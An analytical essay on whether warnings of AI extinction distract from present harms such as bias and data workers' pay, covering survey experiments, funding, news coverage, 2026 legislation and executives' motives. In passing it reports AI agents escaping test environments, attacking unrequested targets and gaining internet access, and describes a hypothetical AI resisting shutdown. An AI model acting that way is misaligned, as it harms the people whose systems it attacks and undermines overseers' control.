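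Swoboda and colleagues make a good point about causes. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. ChatGPT probably increased that fear too. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues infer that AI executives are prominent because of their existing power and resources rather than because of the warnings. They also give examples of companies and politicians attending to present harms, including recent laws on deepfakes.

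They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported but concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, but on some accounts of extinction risk this would do nothing to reduce that risk.

Their analysis is useful, but it requires critics to prove more than they need to. Even if executives owed all their prominence to money, they could still use that prominence to talk about extinction instead of answering questions about data workers. The reconstruction also leaves out the claim that present harms deserve priority, so even a complete refutation of the four effects would not affect Jecker's argument about justice. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check their choice of examples but is not a flaw in their logic.

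### A small chance of a very large loss

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends attention to extinction risk without claiming that extinction is likely. He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments, for example, treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts set the opposite standard, because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worst error.

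Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against it. Their managers agreed at first but then gave in to pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

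An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people rather than seven astronauts, so Price thinks the standard should be far stricter than NASA's. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit. To dismiss the danger, someone would have to be extremely confident that the risk is lower than that. Price says the editors of *Nature* could not have had the expertise for such confidence, and he calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

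Price's argument does not depend on the huge numbers of future people that Müller and Spielkamp object to. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Price also answers the worry that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by inventing a big enough disaster. He says that would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but the ones people propose for AI are "very far from tiny". This answer is only as reliable as those estimates, and nobody can yet check their accuracy. Price replies that decision-makers often have nothing better than rough expert judgement and must choose anyway.

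His rule establishes that extinction deserves some attention. It counts against critics who want to end the conversation, such as the editors of *Nature*, and against Hanna and Bender unless they are certain that the danger is imaginary. It does not count against Lazar and colleagues, who accept that the subject belongs in the discussion. The rule also does not establish how much attention extinction deserves. A danger can be too serious to ignore and still get too much attention, particularly if further money would do little to reduce it.

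### Pursuing both with limited time

Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers in AI safety, go further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME in 2023, and argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Some measures plausibly serve both purposes. A law requiring companies to disclose how they train and test their models would help outsiders look for both bias and dangerous abilities.

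Critics answer that people who agree they should address both kinds of risk still have to divide limited time and money between them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that AI developers must eventually deal with the existential threat, but says policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks. A senator's office has limited staff, and a committee that spends the spring on one bill may not get to another before an election. Price agrees that time and money are finite, but he thinks this is a reason for the two communities to work together and avoid inefficient specialisation. His advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a legislator decide which bill to take up first.

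The critics are right in general that legislative time is limited. Whether extinction warnings have harmed data workers or people who were wrongly arrested depends on what has kept those groups from getting a remedy.

Osorio's complaint says that the police department's policy already treated a face-recognition match as an investigative lead, not as proof of a suspect's identity. If so, the problem seems to have been that police did not follow the policy. More press coverage might have made officers more careful, but Osorio is now seeking a remedy in court, and courts hear cases whether or not the subject is in the news. A lawsuit comes only after the harm, and a statute requiring corroboration of matches everywhere would need some legislative time, though not much, since the rule is short and costs little.

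Data workers have a stronger case that they have lost something. Better pay, paid training and mental health care would cost companies money, so companies have a reason to resist unless customers, journalists or governments press them, and that pressure depends on attention. A law on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities would not help someone who labels images in Nairobi, so one measure does not serve both purposes here. But extinction is only one of the topics that compete with data workers for readers' attention. Most news is not about AI, and low-paid workers in other industries abroad also struggle to get noticed.

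### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it is a mistake to treat extinction and present harms as separate dangers, as the argument so far does. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives Hinton's remark about Gebru's concerns as an example of this separation. The paper distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover.

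A decisive risk is the possibility of one sudden, overwhelming event. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers resources and prevents people from switching it off, because both help it make paperclips, and humanity dies as a side effect. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does.

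On the accumulative path, a disturbance begins in one place, such as an AI system that produces false information. It spreads when other systems and institutions rely on the output. Feedback then makes it worse, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Eventually the damage passes a threshold, after which even a modest shock can cause rapid collapse.

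Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, where problems that might each have been manageable alone build on one another. Propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe what they read cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

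One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but the connected world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for permanent collapse. The 2040 story shows that the steps could fit together but not how likely they are, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to study the question further.

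If the accumulative path is a real possibility, there is less need to choose between the two concerns, because a donor who cared only about preventing extinction would still have reason to fund work on surveillance, disinformation and insecure software. The two paths also require different institutions. Kasirzadeh proposes central, international control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. Governments would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

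Someone might go further and conclude that fixing present problems would make separate work on extinction unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, which people already have good reason to correct. They reply that nobody can tell which failings matter most for extinction without studying how it might happen, and that some failings may be impossible to correct well enough.

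Kasirzadeh's argument also covers some present harms better than others. Wrongful arrests from face recognition fit it fairly well, because they infringe rights and damage trust in the police. Low pay for data workers fits it less well, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. A worker in Nairobi who sorts violent material all day is owed decent pay and medical care even if the job does not affect whether civilisation survives.

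## What tests of the distraction hypothesis have found

Whether extinction warnings have harmed such workers is a factual question, but people argued about it for months in 2023 before anyone looked for evidence. It is hard to answer partly because "distraction" can mean two things. Individual distraction happens when someone who reads about extinction comes to care less about biased decisions or lost jobs. Institutional distraction happens when editors, funders or legislators give those subjects less space, money or time, even if no reader's opinion changes. Researchers have tested individual distraction fairly well, but they have only scattered figures on institutional distraction.

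### Three experiments with news headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test. Their 2025 article in the journal PNAS, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

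Each experiment had four groups. The first read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

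The participants then rated possible consequences of AI on up to three measures: capability (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of an outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant the outcome would be if it happened). Study 1 asked only about capability. The researchers came to think that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so Study 2 asked about those two separately and Study 3 asked about all three.

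The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. The test depended on people taking in the headlines, since they could not have been distracted by them otherwise. The next table gives the headlines' effect on how people rated present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
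|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven changes are positive, whereas most should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. Only the rise in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. In Study 3, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and the present harms as more likely. They thought the two would be about equally serious.

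### The result that points the other way

The exception is Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. How seriously to take this result depends on the last column of the table.

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. That rule works for one test, but anyone who runs many tests will probably get some low p-values by luck. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before they collected their data. If the headlines had no effect, 69 tests would still produce three or four p-values below 0.05 on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 97% if the tests were independent. Adjustment raises each p-value to allow for this.

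After adjustment, the fall in Study 2 has a p-value of 0.051, which is hardly weaker evidence than a value just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt than the p-value does. It had more participants, asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one, and found no fall. Its p-value implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4.

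Study 3 was not an exact repeat of Study 2. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so an effect found only in Britain would not have appeared in Study 3. Study 2's results are also what Jecker and colleagues' idea of contrast would predict. People who had read about extinction thought present harms were, if anything, more likely, but less serious. This is only a hint from one experiment, and repeating it with another British sample would be an easy way to check it.

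The article's title is therefore slightly overstated. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments also have limits that no adjustment can fix. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas newspaper readers have had years of such coverage. Repetition might build up an effect too small to detect after one exposure, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting. The experiments took place in early 2024, before AI models had escaped from test environments into real companies' systems, and people may react differently to warnings that events have partly borne out. The rating scales also let participants give every danger ten out of ten,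 while voters and donors have to choose which dangers to put first.

### A test that made people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each person saw each message about three times.

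Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Most demographic groups ranked them last or second to last, and even people aged 18 to 24, the group that ranked them highest, put them fourth out of six.

Still, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI in several polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. In their own survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about jobs. People asked about each danger separately worry about both to a similar degree, but they find the message about work more persuasive when they have to choose.

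Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks, and the researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. They had already argued that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives, so the result suited their strategy. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for either explanation.

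The test itself also has problems. Picking a message as compelling is much easier than signing a petition or changing a vote, and the test used only three messages per theme. One clumsy line about a chatbot therapist pulled the mental health theme's score down from about average, and a badly written message could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way. The test also came almost a year before Coxon's posts. Their huge audience shows that many people will look at an extinction warning, but not that they will act on it.

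Even so, the forced choice gives no sign that worry about extinction had displaced worry about present harms by late 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners who fear a catastrophe to talk about jobs and children instead, because the resulting laws on safety testing, audits and liability could later restrain the most dangerous systems too. If campaigners follow this advice, their spending will draw attention to some present harms. But they would have less reason to campaign for remedies that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, such as better pay for data workers.

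### Editors, funders and officials

The critics complained about more than the effect on readers' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed research on treating AI as if it were human, including how this affects fears about the future. It concluded that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple version of distraction in individuals. The result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On institutions, the review cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

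*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes one way such a gap could form. If a field defined safety as the prevention of catastrophic harm from future systems, research on present harms would automatically become a lower priority unless someone could show that it also reduced catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted advice on AI safety would not consult people who understand biased decisions, because those people would no longer count as safety experts. The definition alone could cause this, even if nobody lost interest in bias, and a survey of the public would not detect it.

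The mechanism is plausible, and the Bletchley summit was a mild case of it. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risks covered subjects closely related to extinction, while one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of work is fair if those governments and bodies then deal with them.

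### Indicators from 2023 and what has happened since

Swoboda and colleagues think worries about distraction may be overstated, partly because of evidence from late 2023 on searches and funding. These are two of five indicators for the first months after the extinction statement. The others are the social media followings of critics, the policies governments adopted and the history of environmentalism. None of the five is conclusive, and some look different in light of later evidence.

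Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after the risk of extinction from AI became news in the spring of 2023. In a simple statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, interest in extinction had no clear effect on searches for most of the topics, critics and organisations examined. It was associated with slightly fewer searches for copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Other factors could have affected both interest in extinction and these searches, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

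Trippenbach and colleagues looked at searches again in 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Search figures are volatile, but these suggest that the public was never curious enough about extinction for it to displace much attention to other issues, and that a present harm did more than the warnings to prompt searches about regulation.

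Several critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage than before it. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps. One likely reason is that reporters covering Hinton's warnings wanted someone to disagree with him. Follower counts are a weak measure of influence, though, and there seem to be no comparable counts for 2025 or 2026.

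The critics' own organisations have not lost funding in absolute terms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for DAIR. That November ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, and the $500 million Humanity AI pledge followed in 2025. The critics' organisations may still have ended up with a smaller share of funding, since Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025.

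These totals can't show what donors would have given if nobody had warned about extinction. But the two sets of donors are mostly different, which makes large-scale displacement less likely. If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, his money might have gone to fighting malaria or to farm animal welfare, but probably not to data workers in Nairobi. The foundations behind Humanity AI already fund work on AI, so they could move money from bias to extinction risk, though the best-known ones have done little of that so far.

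People who worry about the distant effects of climate change have not obviously distracted others from air pollution. Rich countries took up climate change after bringing air pollution under better control, and poorer countries still treat pollution as urgent. But the comparison with AI is too loose to be of much help, because most people who fear distant climate damage also care about today's heatwaves, while many critics of extinction warnings think the danger is imaginary.

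President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the alarm, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside more severe dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive". If extinction warnings had pushed other harms off the agenda, the order should have been much narrower. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he wanted less regulation, not because he was preoccupied with extinction.

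In 2023, Narayanan co-wrote one of the most careful articles against the extinction statement. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said publicly, "I was wrong about the distraction argument", and added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separated individual opinions from the coalitions that influence policy, much as Freire and colleagues do, and thought events had not confirmed the worry about distraction in either case. He considered the executive order one of many cases in which the AI safety and AI ethics communities had benefited from each other's efforts while generally refusing to work together. This is one expert's judgement, but it carries some weight because he gave up a position he had defended in print.

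### Counting the news

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured whether extinction risk displaces present harms in news coverage, grants or legislation. Displacement should be easiest to measure in newspapers, because anyone can count articles.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, come closest to testing the distraction hypothesis. They gathered 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that described effects of AI and to sort the harmful effects into types. On a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the model did well at identifying articles that described an effect.

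Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include lost jobs and inequality, were the most common type overall. They also led in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning ones wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. Extinction had therefore not come to dominate the news by late 2024, at least on free sites. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample under-represents newspapers that charge readers.

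A total covering almost three years cannot show whether stories about bias became rarer when stories about extinction became more common. Researchers could test this by counting both kinds of story each week before and after a sudden burst of alarm, such as the one after Coxon's posts, and comparing outlets that covered it heavily with outlets that hardly mentioned it. The comparison would be imperfect because editors who like one kind of AI story may like the other too, but it would be much better evidence than anyone has now.

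### What candidates talked about in 2026

By autumn 2026, extinction warnings were more prominent than at any time since 2023. If they distracted voters, the midterm elections should have shown it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls AI a newly prominent issue and reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about lost jobs, rising utility bills that people blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

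Two of these are the themes that did best in the Seismic Foundation's test a year earlier. Candidates have a strong incentive to find out what bothers voters, so their choice of subjects is good, though indirect, evidence that voters had not forgotten present harms. A Transformer poll published in December found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. That fits either concern, because a person might want a slowdown to save their job or to save humanity.

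But candidates chose different harms from those that critics of extinction warnings have written about most. WilmerHale's list of campaign issues omits wrongful arrests, biased decisions about loans and housing, and data workers. Electricity prices affect almost every household, while few people have experienced a false face-recognition match, and data labellers in Nairobi can't vote in US elections. At least on the campaign trail in 2026, the people whom Gebru and Jecker want the public to notice were losing attention to other present harms rather than to extinction risk.

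### What lawmakers drafted

The most ambitious AI bills in Congress concern the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of those models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, has independent organisations check models but sets no binding federal safety standards.
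- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Officials could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

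None of this would do much for a data worker or for someone police arrest because of a false match. Candidates had talked about jobs and electricity, but a month after the election the strongest proposals were about dangerous models, a shift consistent with institutional distraction.

Other explanations fit as well. Hashim and colleagues set out to compare bills on frontier AI, so their article doesn't cover everything Congress is doing. The frontier bills had also taken up little floor time, which is the scarcest legislative resource. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, including one that would require transparency and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The day before, according to the Associated Press, the House had passed a bill on a present harm, the effect of data centres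 on energy costs. That bill is modest and would only require state regulators to consider a standard for charging data centres the full cost of new power.

The bills also respond to past events. By the end of that summer, AI models had broken into real companies' systems, so losing control of a model was no longer only a future danger. A legislator who wants better testing after a break-in is responding to an actual harm, even if the same law might later prevent something much worse.

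A frontier law could hurt people whom AI harms now if it overrode stronger state laws, because states have passed some of the rules on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note, for example, that California enacted several laws on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, was meant to prevent a patchwork of state regulation by setting uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws.

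In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders that called the dangers of advanced AI catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm signed it, as did organisations from outside the AI safety community, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for binding standards and independent evaluations, and for states to keep the right to go further.

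The order of the signatories' requests is less encouraging for critics of extinction warnings. They described their safeguards for advanced AI as the minimum they would accept. Extra protection for children who use chatbots appeared near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The letter did not mention biased decisions or the treatment of data workers. Groups that might have spent September lobbying for consumers were lobbying for frontier rules as well. Whether that harmed consumers depends on what those groups would otherwise have done and on whether the alliance makes it easier to pass other bills later.

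WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold many more hearings on AI from January 2027. The firm lists chip exports to China, military uses of AI, cyberattacks, the testing of models before release, and companies' donations to the White House ballroom project as topics. It also lists bias testing, but expects particular interest in bias that matches the narratives of foreign governments. Hearings on that subject would do little for patients who get worse diagnoses because of their race.

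## Whether the warnings serve the people who give them

Congress may soon test some companies' AI models, and several of those companies have asked for such testing. When executives call their own product dangerous and ask for rules, critics suspect that the executives expect to gain something.

Critics disagree about what tech leaders gain from their warnings. In a 2023 essay for Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing." A technology powerful enough to end humanity sounds worth buying, and businesses and governments that hold back may fear losing to competitors. If the warnings are advertisements, the companies with the most AI to sell should warn most often, and the warnings should bring in money.

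Calo also argued that talking about a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm they already do. Reducing bias, energy use and job losses takes staff and money. He predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly computer science laboratories. In September 2026, Lennard similarly called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not executives believe in the risk. If executives warn about future machines to shift blame away from their present conduct, their warnings should come when criticism of that conduct is growing.

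The remaining charge is regulatory capture, which comes in two contradictory versions. Calo expected the companies to end up with "easier rules", while people who oppose regulation expect strict rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance, now the vice president, had made versions of the same argument by 2024. If the opponents of regulation are right, companies that warn should support demanding laws, whereas Calo's version implies that they should fight such laws and welcome weak ones.

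### Which executives warned before 2025

Executives' statements up to the end of 2024 fit poorly with the charge that the warnings are advertising. Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the risk of extinction or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of a takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Zuckerberg also thought extinction warnings were bad for business. In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Elon Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

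Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large AI models, gained more from the AI boom than almost anyone, and it evidently did not need to frighten anybody to sell its chips. Its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In the middle of that rise, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

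The warnings came mainly from Musk and the heads of the specialist laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A critic could answer that young laboratories benefit more from alarm than large companies do, because they must attract investors and talented staff. OpenAI's history offers some support for this. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI safely, and that year Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more optimistic as the company grew. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only specific downside it named was disruption to jobs.

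Someone might behave like this because he had used fear to recruit people and dropped it once the money arrived, because he had changed his mind, or because his lawyers and investors had told him to stop alarming people. If the first or third explanation is right, talk of extinction had become a burden to a large AI company by 2024, which is the opposite of what the claim that such warnings are advertising predicts.

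Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also changed his emphasis. He published a long essay on AI's benefits in October 2024. In January 2026 he urged readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) to avoid "doomerism" and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024.

### How the companies treated actual bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious test of the capture charge, in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Developers of cheaper models were exempt, so the burden would have fallen on the richest firms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The next table compares the companies' positions on the bill with their leaders' reactions to the slowdown Amodei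 proposed two years later.

| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | Slowdown in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Amodei proposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Altman supported it |
| Google | Opposed | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its direction |
| Meta | Opposed | Zuckerberg opposed it |
| Musk's AI company | Musk supported it | Musk supported it |

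OpenAI and Google fought strict rules when they had a chance to accept them. That counts against Sacks's version of the capture charge and fits Calo's better. Calo had noted in 2023 that Altman signed the extinction statement while warning the European Union that OpenAI might leave if the rules there became too burdensome.

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic already published such plans, so complying would take it little extra work. In January 2026, Amodei still called transparency laws for every frontier company "the right place to start," according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

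Karpf (2026) complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei consistently asks for regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage". The pattern is real, but it also has an innocent explanation. A company that adopts a practice because it thinks it prevents accidents will naturally want its competitors to do the same.

By September 2026 OpenAI's official position had changed. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would keep supporting state laws that strengthened AI safety, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a main donor to Leading the Future, which wants a federal law to override state ones. Although he gave the money personally, the donation makes OpenAI's support for state laws harder to trust. Anthropic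 is funding the other side in the same elections, so neither version of the capture charge describes the whole industry.

### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement that could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

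His plan had three steps, none of which meant halting the training of models. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

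Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He compared this research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also said that calling for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

Berkowitz describes what followed that Saturday. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at lunchtime, and in an interview released the same day he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In the evening Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

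AI share prices had already been falling during that week's alarm, as Lennard acknowledges, although many things move share prices. Members of Congress were already begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, observed that few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it.

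The critics' doubts were partly about timing. Lennard pointed out that the warnings arrived as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was once again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

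The timing fits these suspicions, but it also fits Amodei's stated reasons, since the summer's escapes had just happened. His essay only partly supports the blame-shifting charge. The Associated Press listed uncontrolled hacking among the awkward subjects that companies would like to avoid, yet Amodei used a hacking incident as one of his two main arguments and said that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic. He asked every frontier company to act as if the escape had been its own, rather than blaming OpenAI alone. But his opening list of dangers, which covered loss of control, misuse by attackers and economic disruption, did not include data centres or military targeting.

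### What the companies had done by December

That night, according to Berkowitz, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law made them. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their call would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

A company's refusal to slow down alone does not show that its chief executive's warnings are insincere. Slowing down may only hand customers to a competitor, so an executive who sincerely feared extinction might refuse as readily as a cynical one. Steps that a company can take whatever its rivals do, such as letting outsiders inspect its work, are better evidence of sincerity. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

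OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's own account, says it did so because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company lost time, but the pause was a response to a specific accident and lasted eleven days.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this because nobody had forced the company to sign, but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

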